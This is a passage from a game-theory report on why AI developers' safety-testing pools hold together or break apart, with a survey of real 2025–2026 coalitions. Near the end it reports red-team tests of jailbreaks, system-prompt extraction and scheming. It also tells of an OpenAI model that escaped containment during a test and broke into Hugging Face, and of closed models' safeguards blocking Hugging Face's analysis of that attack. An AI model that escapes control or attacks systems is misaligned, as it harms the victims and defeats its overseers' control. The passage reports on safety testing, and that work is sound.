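Dividing the full pool's benefits differently does not help. Each pair can now share its 5 as it likes, so the earlier threshold for developers who can pay one another applies. The pool has to produce at least 7.5, or 2.5 per developer, and at g = 2.2 it produces only 6.6. The core is therefore non-empty from g = 2 without payments, but only from g = 2.5 with them. (If the developers could split their staff between partners, as described earlier, they would produce 7.5 and have a stable arrangement either way.)

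The breakup is also wasteful, because a pair and a lone developer produce only 5. The pool produces enough to offer any one pair more than it could get on its own, but not enough to do this for all three pairs at once.

The result would be different if only the full pool could use payments, perhaps because a competition authority had approved them for an industry-wide pool but not for private pairs. If the core is non-empty without these payments, it stays non-empty with them. When payments make possible an outcome that everyone prefers to a stable one, the developers can move to it, and smaller groups will have even less reason to leave. Payments can also create stability where there was none. At g = 1.9, developer 3 could give up 1.4 of its 1.9, paying 0.2 to developer 1 and 1.2 to developer 2, for final payoffs of 2.1, 3.1 and 0.5. This outcome is stable for the same reason as the unequal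 plan of (2, 3, 1) described earlier.

### Limited and costly payments

Real payments probably fall between these extremes. If companies can reimburse only testing costs, the compensation one can offer another is limited. Suppose developer 2's share of the cost of its joint test with developer 1 is 0.3, already deducted from its payoff of 2. By covering the whole share, developer 1 can raise developer 2's payoff to at most 2.3. If the same limit applies to every pair, equal payoffs in the full pool are stable when g is at least 2.3.

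Payments can also lose value along the way, as in Bludov and Musin's example of a bank that charges a fee. Let the recipient gain r for every unit that the payer gives up, where r is between 0 and 1. The loss might come from legal work, taxes, or having to spend the money on testers who are less useful than a rival's. If developer 1 pays t to developer 2, their payoffs outside the pool are

3 − t and 2 + rt.

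Some payment t makes both exceed g exactly when g is less than (2 + 3r)/(1 + r). The core is empty when g is below this threshold and non-empty otherwise, even if the full pool divides its benefits unequally.

| Value that reaches the recipient | Lowest g at which the full pool is stable |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.33 |
| 90% | 2.47 |
| All | 2.5 |

At g = 2.2, payments break up the pool if more than a quarter of their value reaches the recipient, so even a rough exchange between money and assurance could break it up. Imperfect trade may therefore remove the stability that the NTU model predicts, and critics of the model cannot dismiss the problem by pointing out that companies can trade in this way.

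### How payments can rescue a pool

Payments have the opposite effect in the budget example, where developer 3 dislikes test A. Without payments, the core is empty because no mix of the two tests keeps all three developers in the pool.

With payments, the pool can spend its three units of budget on test B, which gives each developer 1. Developer 3 then pays 1/3 to each of the others, and the final payoffs are 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3. No group can do better, even if its members can pay one another after leaving:

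| Group | Total payoff in the pool | Highest total if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 or 2 alone | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Developer 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Developers 1 and 2 | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| Developer 3 with developer 1 or 2 | 5/3 | 4/3 |

All three developers together cannot raise their total above 3 either. A unit of B is worth 1/3 to each of them, or 1 in total, while a unit of A is worth only 2/3 in total after subtracting developer 3's loss.

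However, the stability that payments restore is fragile, and no developer gains from it. The payoffs are the same as when developers 1 and 2 run test A together and developer 3 runs test B alone. Developer 3 gives up its whole gain from membership and gets 1/3 in every stable division. If payments lose any value, even 1%, the core becomes empty again, because developer 3 would have to pay more than it gains by joining.

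A pool that produces a surplus would be more stable. Suppose developer 3 values a unit of B at 1/2 instead of 1/3, with everything else unchanged. It would get 1/2 on its own and 3/2 from three units of B in the full pool. The core is still empty without payments, because running enough of test A to satisfy the other two would leave developer 3 with at most 1/3, less than it gets alone. With payments, developer 3 can now give up to 1 and still be no worse off than alone. The others need only 1/3 each, so the pool remains stable even if a third of the payment is lost.

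The two examples differ in who needs compensation. In the budget example, developer 3 gains a lot from the full pool's plan and can compensate the others for giving up test A. In the lopsided example, the developers already share the full pool's benefits equally, but the stronger partner in each pair can compensate the other for leaving the full pool.

### Subsidies and exit costs

A government or foundation could support the full pool without any payments between rivals. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* represents such a subsidy as an addition to the full pool's budget that groups lose if they leave. In the original budget example, an extra quarter of a unit, or about 8% of the budget, is enough. The pool can then run 0.75 units of test A and 2.5 units of test B, which gives payoffs of 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3, and no group gains by leaving. Payments between members could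 achieve this without a subsidy only if they lost no value in transfer.

For the lopsided tests at g = 1.9, a subsidy worth 0.1 to each developer raises everyone's payoff to 2 and makes the pool stable, at a total cost of 0.3. If the developers can also pay one another freely, the subsidy has to raise the total payoff from 5.7 to 7.5, which costs 1.8. A funder that wanted to keep the pool together would therefore spend less if the developers could not pay one another.

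Sometimes the members' own gains do not justify a subsidy. In Amar's example, two travellers can each travel alone at a cost of 4, but they slow each other down when they share the roads, and their combined cost is 9. The smallest subsidy that would persuade both to keep sharing is 1, the difference between 9 and the total of 8 if they travelled alone. Two developers who got in each other's way in a shared facility would be in the same position. An outside funder should pay them to test together only if the public benefits in some way that the companies do not count.

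The subsidy must also depend on staying in the full pool. If the government gave the same support to every pair, developers in the lopsided example would get 2.1 by leaving and 2 by staying, instead of 2 and 1.9, so they would still gain by leaving.

Exit penalties work the same way without spending public money. At g = 1.9, a penalty of just over 0.1 for each developer that leaves would make every weaker partner prefer the full pool. If developers could pay each other freely, the penalty would have to be at least 0.6 each, because a pair would have 5 to share if it left and only 3.8 if it stayed. The penalty might be a lost deposit, a notice period, or loss of access to the pool's findings.

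Kapelko's intermediary uses exclusion for this purpose. A lab that avoids the fee by dealing directly with a partner saves one fee, but loses its place in all later deals if the intermediary finds out. The threat works if the lab expects those deals to be worth more than the fee it saves. This is more likely when the lab cares about the future and has few other partners. Kapelko argues that the small number of leading labs makes the threat strong. Having so few labs could also make exclusion legally risky, since being shut out by most of an industry can seriously harm a competitor. The Senate bill's exemption for exchanges explicitly does not cover boycotts.

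An exit cost can also protect a bad pool, just as a ban on pair tests could. At g = 1, a cost of 1 for each departing developer would be enough. A subsidy has to offer the members something, but a high enough exit cost can hold together a pool that does hardly any useful testing.

### Compute credits and wider deals

Instead of cash, a developer could offer its partner computing power for safety tests only. Such credits would be closer to assurance than money is and harder to misuse, and the Senate bill's definition of assistance would probably cover them. Kapelko warns that labs that share computing power and data may build more capable systems sooner, which could increase the risk of a disaster even if both labs gain.

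Restricted credits are likely to lose value, because a developer with plenty of computing power and too few testers has little use for more computing power. They can still break up a pool. Suppose developer 1 gives up 0.6 to provide credits worth only 0.3 to developer 2. After their lopsided joint test and this transfer, developer 1 would have 2.4 and developer 2 would have 2.3, so both would prefer leaving to a full pool at g = 2.2. The pool could avoid this by issuing the credits itself and making them valid only for members, so that only the full pool could use them as payments.

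Companies could also bargain over testing and other issues together. In the original budget example, suppose that developer 3 has unusually good information about attempts to steal AI models. Sharing it raises the payoff of each of the other two by 1/3 and lowers developer 3's own payoff by 0.1. If the pool spends its whole budget on test B and developer 3 shares the information, the payoffs are 4/3, 4/3 and 0.9. Unlike the cash payments, this leaves developer 3 much better off than it would be alone, because sharing the information raises the total payoff, while cash only moves it between developers.

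The arrangement works only if developers 1 and 2 lose the information when they leave. If they could keep it under a separate contract, they would run test A alone and get 5/3 each. But sharing information about thefts only with members of a testing pool might leave everyone less secure if the negotiations failed. Pairs could also use favours like cash. If developer 1 could do a favour that lowered its own payoff by 0.1 and raised developer 2's by 0.5, their payoffs from the lopsided test would become 2.9 and 2.5, and they would leave a full pool at g = 2.2.

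Wider deals may also attract more attention from competition authorities. Exchanging security information for testing help has an obvious safety purpose, but if developers also agreed on release dates or customer terms, regulators would have reason to suspect that safety was a pretext.

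## What outsiders do after a group leaves

The examples so far have given each group of developers a fixed set of payoffs, V(S), that it could reach by leaving the pool. This works only if the group's payoffs do not depend on what the others do afterwards, but safety testing often has spillovers. If two developers discover a new kind of jailbreak and publish a defence, a third can use it without having tested anything, but it gets nothing if the two stop testing. The third developer's gain from leaving a pool therefore depends on how the other two would react, so V(S) cannot be defined without an assumption about their reaction.

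In *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, a study of countries that pollute one another, Chander and Tulkens (1994) called this difficulty "a major unsolved problem" of long standing. Theorists have since proposed several assumptions about how outsiders behave, and Stamatopoulos (2016) points out that each leads to a different version of the core.

### Tests that benefit everyone

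In this invented example, each of three developers can run one test. A test costs the developer that runs it 1.5 and gives every developer a benefit of 1, whether or not that developer belongs to a pool. The developers cannot pay one another.

| Tests run | Payoff to each developer that tests | Payoff to each developer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | – |

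A developer acting alone never tests, because whatever the others do, it gains 0.5 by not testing: it saves 1.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own test. If all three act alone, the only Nash equilibrium is that none of them tests, and each gets 0. If all three join the pool, each gets 1.5.

Suppose developer 3 leaves the full pool and stops testing. If the other two also stop, it gets 0 and regrets leaving. If they continue, it gets 2 and is better off than before. It is then free-riding, or benefiting from tests without contributing to them.

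### Five assumptions about outsiders

Robert Aumann introduced the most pessimistic assumption, that outsiders do whatever hurts the departing group most. The outcomes that no group would gain by leaving under this assumption form the alpha-core. Chander and Tulkens assume that the outsiders split up and each does what is best for itself, given what everyone else is doing. Their assumption gives the gamma-core.

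A third assumption is that outsiders keep to the actions they would have chosen if nobody had ever cooperated. Reddy and Zaccour (2014), in *A friendly computable characteristic function*, study the resulting delta-core. Its main advantage is easier calculation. With 16 regions negotiating over the climate, the gamma assumption requires a separate equilibrium for each of 65,534 coalitions, whereas the delta assumption requires one equilibrium in total, plus a simpler optimisation for each coalition. This advantage matters much less for a testing pool of six developers, where the gamma assumption would require only 62 equilibria.

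Outsiders might also stay together and choose the best plan for their own group. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) uses the name "delta-core" for this case, but here it always means that outsiders keep their non-cooperative actions.

Finally, outsiders might continue exactly as agreed, as if nobody had left.

| What outsiders do | One developer leaves | Two leave and both test | Is the full pool stable? |
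|---|---|---|---|
| Their worst (alpha) | 0 | 0.5 each | Yes |
| Split up and respond individually (gamma) | 0 | 0.5 each | Yes |
| Keep their non-cooperative actions (delta) | 0 | 0.5 each | Yes |
| Stay together | 2 | 0.5 each | No |
| Continue exactly as agreed | 2 | 1.5 each | No |

The first three assumptions agree here because not testing is both a lone developer's best choice and the one that harms the others most. They also make it stable for developers 1 and 2 to test while developer 3 does not, which gives payoffs of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. Developers 1 and 2 would like developer 3 to contribute, but they could get no more than 0.5 each by leaving together. Developer 3 has no reason to leave or to agree to test. Pessimistic assumptions about outsiders can therefore make free-riding within a pool stable, as well as full cooperation.

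In other games the first three assumptions can give different answers. When a group of countries reduces its pollution, outsiders may respond by polluting more. The gamma assumption includes this response and the delta assumption leaves it out, so a departing group expects to do at least as well under delta. For Chander and Tulkens's class of pollution games, Reddy and Zaccour prove that the delta-core is non-empty and lies inside the gamma-core. Something similar could happen with testing if outsiders tested less whenever a departing pair tested more. These results assume transferable payoffs, so they may not hold for developers that cannot pay one another.

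When payoffs are not transferable, the gamma assumption must also specify how the departing group chooses its plan. Under the usual definition, the group maximises its members' total payoff. Without payments, members may disagree about which plan to follow, and outsiders may respond differently to each plan. The choice makes no difference in the example, because an outsider acting alone never tests.

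### When worst-case outsiders guarantee a core

Under the alpha assumption, a coalition blocks an outcome only if it has a joint plan that makes every member strictly better off whatever the outsiders do. Few plans meet this standard, so stable outcomes exist under fairly general conditions. Scarf (1971), in *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution for a General Class*, proved that a game with finitely many players has a non-empty alpha-core if it meets the following conditions, which *On Existence of alpha-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players* (2022) restates:

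- Each player's set of possible actions is convex and compact. Convexity means that any average of two available actions is also available. For actions that are lists of numbers, compactness means that the set is bounded and includes its limits.
- Each player's payoff changes continuously with everyone's actions.
- Each payoff is quasi-concave in the actions of all the players together. If two joint plans each give a player at least some amount, any average of the plans must also give it at least that amount.

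The theorem follows from Scarf's earlier result that every balanced game has a non-empty core. Suppose that each coalition S in a balanced family with intensities λ(S) has a plan that guarantees its members their payoffs in a given vector x. Each player then averages the actions it would take in its coalitions' plans, weighting each by λ(S). The grand coalition can carry out this combined plan because the action sets are convex.

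For player 1, the combined plan is an average of several outcomes, one for each coalition that includes player 1. In each outcome, the coalition's members follow their plan while the outsiders take some average of their actions in other plans. The coalition's plan guarantees player 1 at least x₁ whatever the outsiders do, so each outcome gives player 1 at least x₁, and by quasi-concavity their average does too. The same argument works for every other player, so the grand coalition can provide x and the game is balanced.

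The three developers do not quite meet Scarf's conditions if they must run each test in full or not at all. If they can run any fraction of a test at the same fraction of its cost and benefit, all the conditions hold. Large set-up costs would violate the conditions, though a particular game might still have a non-empty alpha-core.

A small change to the definition can remove the guarantee. The beta-core lets a departing coalition choose its plan after seeing what the outsiders do, which makes blocking easier. Scarf showed that games with an empty beta-core are easy to construct, according to *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core* (Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis, 2025).

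### Threats that nobody would carry out

The alpha-core is general because it allows outsiders to make threats, including ones that would badly hurt the outsiders themselves. In *Cores of games with positive externalities*, Chander (2010) gives the example of two companies that share a market. Each could in principle drive the other's profit to zero, so the alpha-core contains every division of their maximum joint profit, even one that gives a company nothing. He quotes the game theorist John Harsanyi, who expected each side in a conflict to weigh the harm it could do to its opponent against the harm it would suffer.

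The worst response to an AI developer's departure might be to publish a working attack on that developer's model. This could harm the public, expose the publishers to lawsuits and perhaps reveal weaknesses in their own models. Under the alpha-core, the threat would still count in full, so a pool that treats one of its members very badly might qualify as stable.

To exclude threats that outsiders would not carry out, *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) considers only responses that leave the outsiders no worse off than they were before the group left. This rule gives little guidance in the three-developer example because no response meets it. Once developer 3 stops testing, each of the others can get at most 1, less than the 1.5 it had before.

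Treutlein instead supposes that outsiders may form any coalitions they like, but that each coalition must choose a plan that is Pareto efficient for its own members. Outsiders can then be selfish but cannot hurt themselves merely to punish a leaver. He proves that the core is still non-empty if each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's actions, as it is in the example. The benefits of real tests may not add up this way, because two developers' tests may find the same flaw or be useful only in combination.

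### Outsiders who continue as agreed

At the other extreme, a departing group might expect everyone else to keep acting as agreed. The NTU core then consists of the outcomes of strong Nash equilibria. A strong Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no group can make all its members strictly better off by changing its own actions while everyone else's stay the same.

Amar gives a short proof. If a group can improve all its members' payoffs in this way, it can block the agreement under the fixed-outsider assumption. Conversely, any plan it could use to block the agreement is a joint change of this kind. The result applies to the payoffs from the agreed actions. Each agreement has to be tested separately because a group's options depend on what the outsiders have agreed to do.

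In Amar's example of two travellers, whether an agreement is stable depends on what the other traveller is assumed to do when one leaves. In one agreement they take different routes, at costs of 4 and 5. If either switches routes while the other continues as planned, the switcher's cost rises to 7 or 8, so the agreement is stable. But if a traveller who left would have the roads to itself, either could travel at a cost of 4, and the one with a cost of 5 would leave.

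With two players, a Nash equilibrium that is also Pareto efficient is always stable under the fixed-outsider assumption, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone and the two cannot both gain by changing together. With three or more players, a stability check must also cover groups that include more than one player but not all of them.

Strong Nash equilibria often do not exist. In the testing example, any developer that runs a test would gain 0.5 by stopping while the others continue. Only when nobody tests does no developer gain by changing its own choice, but all three would then do better by testing together, so no agreement is stable.

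Full testing is stable under all five assumptions if a test costs less than its benefit to the developer that runs it. At a cost of 0.9, for example, full testing gives each developer 2.1, and one that stopped would get 2. But the developers would run these tests even without a pool, so the assumption about outsiders matters most for the additional tests that a pool makes possible.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

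Cooperation can also harm those left out. Two developers might agree on a testing standard that customers then expect of a third, which cannot afford it. In such cases, the most pessimistic assumption for a departing group is that the outsiders stay together, whereas when cooperation benefits non-members, it is that they split up.

An inconsistent assumption can make the core empty. In Treutlein's earlier example, players 1 and 2 each raise their payoff from 5 to 8 by cooperating, while player 3's falls from 15 to 5. Under the delta assumption, player 3 expects the others to act alone if it leaves, so it demands at least 15 to stay. Players 1 and 2 demand at least 8 each. No plan provides all three amounts, so the core is empty.

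However, player 3's expectation is doubtful, because players 1 and 2 have good reason to cooperate after it leaves. If player 3 expects this, it can count on only 5, and the outcome (8, 8, 5) becomes stable. Before using the delta assumption for a testing pool, a modeller should therefore check whether the remaining developers would go back to working alone.

### Why a pool of two can be stable

To test whether a pool is stable, economists who study cartels and climate treaties often consider one member or outsider at a time, which is simpler than using the core. They call a pool internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. They assume that after each move, the new pool does what is best for its own members.

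In the example, this test selects a pool of two:

- With no pool, each developer gets 0. Two developers can form a pool and get 0.5 each.
- In a pool of two, each member gets 0.5. If one leaves, the other stops testing and both get 0, so neither leaves. The outsider gets 2 and would get only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out.
- In a pool of three, each member gets 1.5. If one leaves, the other two still gain from testing together, so the leaver gets 2.

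The pool of two produces a total of 3, compared with 4.5 for the full pool. The outsider does four times as well as either member, so each developer would rather let the other two form the pool.

Adding developers would not make the stable pool larger if each test still costs 1.5 and benefits everyone by 1. With ten developers, the full pool would give each of them 8.5, for a total of 85. But a member would leave any pool of three or more, because the others would continue without it. The stable pool would still have two members, who would get 0.5 each, while the other eight developers would get 2 each. The total would be 17, a fifth of the full pool's total.

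A higher cost of testing can make the stable pool larger. At a cost of 4.5, a pool needs at least five members for its tests to be worthwhile. A pool of five is stable because the other four would stop testing if anyone left. Its members get 0.5 each and the five outsiders get 5 each, for a total of 27.5, half of the 55 that a full pool of ten would produce. In this model, free-riding therefore wastes a larger share of the possible gains when the cost of testing is lower. This result depends on all the developers being alike. A developer with unusually good red-teamers might be so important that the others could not continue without it.

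### The dispute over the gamma assumption

Under the gamma-core's assumption, the remaining members split up and stop testing when one member leaves, whereas under the treaty test they stay together for as long as this benefits them.

Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, illustrates the disagreement with three identical countries that pollute one another. Full cooperation gives each country a payoff of 1/3. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver gets 3/8 and the others get 1/8 each. If all three act separately, each gets 0. The leaver therefore gains only if the other two stay together. The obvious objection to the gamma assumption is that they should, since 1/8 is better than 0.

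The original defence of assuming that outsiders split up was that a cautious group would expect the arrangement that is worst for it, which is a split when spillovers are beneficial. This explains why a cautious developer might stay in the coalition, but a developer that expects the others to continue cooperating has no reason to be so cautious.

Chander's later defence is that splitting up can serve the remaining members' own interests. He assumes that coalitions can re-form as well as break up, and that their members look ahead to the final outcome. If the pair splits up, all three countries have a reason to return to full cooperation. Each member of the pair gives up 1/8 now and expects 1/3 later. If β is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, splitting up is worthwhile when β/3 exceeds 1/8, or when β is above 3/8.

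The same calculation applies to the testing pool. After developer 3 leaves, the other two can get 0.5 each in every round by testing as a pair. If they stop for one round and the full pool then re-forms, each gets nothing in that round and 1.5 in every later round. Stopping is better for them if β is above 1/3.

This defence is weak because it expects developer 3 to return. Developer 3 may instead expect the others to give up and start testing again without it. If it thinks they will do so after one round, it can return immediately and get 1.5 in every round, or hold out and get 0 now and 2 in every later round. Holding out is better if β is above 3/4. Patience therefore makes developer 3 more willing to hold out, as well as making the pair more willing to wait for it to return.

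Economists call such a contest a war of attrition. Chander (2010) discusses a version by Eric Maskin in which players can make payments. Three players, a, b and c, produce 24 together. As pairs, a and b produce 12, a and c produce 13, and b and c produce 14. A player left out of a pair gets 9 by free-riding, and if nobody cooperates everyone gets 0.

Suppose player a can commit to staying out. Players b and c then form a pair, and the final payoffs are 9 for a, 10 for b and 4 for c. All three could do better if a then joined the pair, for example with payoffs of 9.5, 10.25 and 4.25. But if c expects that a can join later, c may refuse to work with b, hoping to free-ride while a and b form the pair.

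Chander models the negotiation as a game that repeats until some coalition forms. He proves that if the gamma-core is non-empty and the grand coalition would divide its payoff according to it, everyone cooperates in the equilibrium he describes. The proof relies on the players expecting any smaller coalition to dissolve. This expectation is self-fulfilling because dissolving is in the members' interest if full cooperation will follow. But with three players, an expectation that a pair will carry on without the third might also be self-fulfilling.

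Chander (2003) acknowledges that the repeated game has other equilibria. If players are impatient, two of them may cooperate while the third free-rides. He argues that full cooperation is the natural outcome to focus on because it treats identical players alike and gives them higher payoffs than the other symmetric equilibria. This argument is less convincing for AI developers, whose resources and need for testing differ. One company may already have a reputation for testing regardless of what its rivals do, which makes it an obvious target for free-riding.

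Chander argues that countries sometimes adopt an all-or-nothing rule, and cites the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which can take effect only if all current and potential nuclear powers join. He also asked whether other countries would abandon the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States refused to take part. They did not, and the protocol took effect in 2005.

A testing pool could copy the nuclear treaty by ending every member's obligations as soon as one member left. But after developer 3 left, developers 1 and 2 would want to sign a new contract with each other, because testing would still give them 0.5 each. Unless something prevented this, developer 3 could still expect to get 2 by leaving.

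AI developers' threat to stop testing if a rival leaves is probably hard to believe. Carrying it out would make their own models less safe, and their release dates may not leave time to wait for the rival to return. They would also struggle to explain to customers or regulators why they had abandoned useful safety tests. The threat is more believable for expensive projects that need every member's help, because the remaining members would have to stop anyway.

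### Withholding findings from a leaver

The remaining members could keep testing but withhold the results from the leaver, which would hurt them much less than stopping their tests. In the example, developers 1 and 2 still get 0.5 each if they test as a pair and share nothing with developer 3, who gets 0 instead of 2.

Members can let outsiders have some of the benefit. Suppose that each test still gives every member 1 but gives an outsider only s, where s is between 0 and 1. If developer 3 leaves and the others continue, it gets 2s. It has no reason to leave if 2s is at most the 1.5 it gets by staying, so members can let outsiders have up to three quarters of the benefit.

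Withholding also changes the result of the treaty test. If s is below 0.75, the outsider gains by joining a pool of two, and no member gains by leaving the resulting pool of three. The full pool is then stable even though nobody expects the others to stop testing.

A larger pool can share even more. In a pool of n developers, a member gets n − 1.5 by staying and (n − 1)s by leaving, so it stays if s is at most

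(n − 1.5)/(n − 1).

With six developers, outsiders can receive up to 90% of the benefit. A developer that leaves saves only 0.5 by not testing, regardless of the pool's size, but it has more findings to lose when the pool is larger.

The pool could balance keeping its members and protecting the public by warning every developer about serious flaws and reserving its test suites, detailed methods and less urgent findings for members. This works only if the reserved material is valuable enough to make developers want to belong. If nearly all the benefit comes from the urgent warnings, sharing them removes most of the reason to be a member.

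Withholding safety findings from outsiders is dangerous when a developer stays out anyway, perhaps because its lawyers object to the pool or it will not expose its models to rivals. Its users then face risks that other companies already know how to reduce. The members might suffer too, since a serious accident at one company could lead to stricter rules for all developers or make the public trust them less.

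Suppose that, without the findings, developer 3 is likely enough to have an accident that developers 1 and 2 each lose an expected 0.2, and that sharing the findings would prevent this loss. Once developer 3 has left, the others get 0.5 each by sharing and 0.3 each by withholding. They would therefore prefer to share, and developer 3 could leave expecting them to. Withholding is still better for them than stopping their tests, which would leave them with −0.2 each, but they might need a binding rule to make the threat to withhold believable.

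A competitive advantage could change this calculation. If keeping the findings secret won each member business worth more than 0.2, the members would withhold them even without a rule. The threat would then be believable, but the members' motive should worry the public and might interest competition authorities.

The members may also be unable to keep their findings secret. Findings can leak through shared testers, as described earlier, and a developer can sometimes work out a flaw from the way a rival fixes it. In the example, withholding fails if a leaver can still obtain a little more than three quarters of the benefit.

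## Actual developer coalitions and what can be checked

A threat to withhold findings only works if members have shared findings the others would not want to lose. Since 2025, arrangements between AI developers have ranged from two companies adversarially testing each other's models to six companies each promising to hire an auditor.

### The 2025 mutual tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models that the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It reached the Claude models through a public API, which any software developer can use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

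| OpenAI's test | Method | Result for the Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Perfect scores for both, as for o3 |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | Slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of errors by the automatic grader |
| Factual questions | The model answers without web access | Refused as much as 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but gave more false answers |
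| Scheming | 13 scenarios that tempt the model to deceive, each run 100 times | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; almost no difference between the companies |

The models sometimes failed in different ways. In one test, a model had to tutor a student in mathematics without revealing the answer. Sonnet 4 was better than o3 at resisting appeals to authority, such as a message that cited a "program director". But o3 was better at resisting users who claimed that the rules had changed during the conversation.

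It is harder to tell how much assurance each company gained. OpenAI reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models, such as too much cooperation with misuse, generally matched problems it was already working on. Some of Anthropic's tests covered less familiar topics, including whistleblowing, and OpenAI also used the exercise to re-examine its own tests. OpenAI's account suggests that the main benefit was confirmation, though a company has little reason to publicize a serious flaw that its rival had to point out.

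The results also do not show which company benefited more. Scheming rates were similar for both companies' models, even though OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios by attacking its own smaller reasoning models, and such scenarios might be expected to find fewer problems in Claude. OpenAI warned against direct comparisons.

The companies shared tests and results, but not unreleased models. Other developers did not take part but could read the published reports. Neither company had an ongoing membership to give up, and a company that refused to repeat the exercise would lose only the other's newest tests. Because the models were already public, each company could also have run many of the tests without an agreement, as far as the other's terms of use allowed. The gain from cooperating was therefore smaller than the full value of the tests.

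### Shared findings and common standards

The Frontier Model Forum pools findings among more companies. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Its *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

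Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell whether or how the Forum would enforce the agreement, because its full text is not public. A company that left would presumably stop receiving new findings but keep what it had already learned.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working on safety with two other members, Anthropic and Google. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the work had been under way for several weeks and that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies had begun discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,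 publicly called for developers to coordinate testing and auditing.

They hope to launch this body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes four planned functions. The body would:

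- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments;
- accredit independent auditors.

The founders have not decided whether the body should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the working group doubt it has enough resources. If the new body ran its own tests, its members would have to share scarce expert time, and some might benefit much more than others. If it only wrote rules and accredited auditors, members would have to agree on the rules instead.

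Meta and many developers of open models will probably be outside the first round of assessments, though the standards might cover them later if their models become capable enough. Critics quoted by 李 worry that the body could become a barrier to entry.

A developer that left the planned Standards Authority might lose a great deal or almost nothing. The founders are modelling it on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they have not set out any enforcement powers. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that left could lose its business. A purely private AI body would have no such power over its members unless customers, insurers or governments began to require membership.

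### Open tools and outside auditors

In July 2026, Nvidia announced a different kind of coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members build and share open AI tools for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) names Cisco, Cloudflare, Databricks, Hugging Face, IBM and Thinking Machines Lab among the founders. The article does not list OpenAI, Anthropic or Google among them, but it leaves almost two dozen founders unnamed.

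Shortly before the launch, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI then revealed that the attacker was one of its own models, which had escaped containment during a safety test. The incident gave Hugging Face good reason to want tools that no other company could restrict.

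If the alliance's tools are truly open, a company can benefit from them without being a member. A company that left would lose only some influence over what the others build, and perhaps early access or technical help, so the alliance is easy to leave.

The White House accord of September 2026 involves the least pooling. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and have since agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their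 work. A company that withdrew would mainly risk its reputation and its relationship with the government.

Companies can belong to several of these arrangements at once. In the table, Forum membership is as of June 2026.

| Company | 2025 mutual tests | Frontier Model Forum | Planned standards body | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Founders | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | Founder | Yes |
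| Meta | No | Yes | Not expected at first | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | No | Yes | Not founders | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceX | No | No | Not founders | Yes |

Real companies are more like the developers who could split their staff between partners than those in the three-developer example, who had to leave the full pool to join a pair. Anthropic did not have to leave the Forum to plan a standards body with OpenAI and Google. A new group is therefore not in itself evidence that an old one has failed.

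### Mutual tests, standards and audits are different games

In mutual testing, as in the lopsided pair tests, a developer's payoff depends on who its partner is.

A common standard applies the same rules to every member, and members can disagree about which rules to choose, as in the budget example, where one developer disliked a test that the others wanted. A standard can also harm companies that had no say in it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a related dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei argues that their developers cannot withdraw access or update safeguards after release. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, reply that closer scrutiny of these models could entrench the largest companies. If a standard changes what outsiders can achieve, nobody can calculate the outsiders' payoffs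 without first knowing what the standards body will do.

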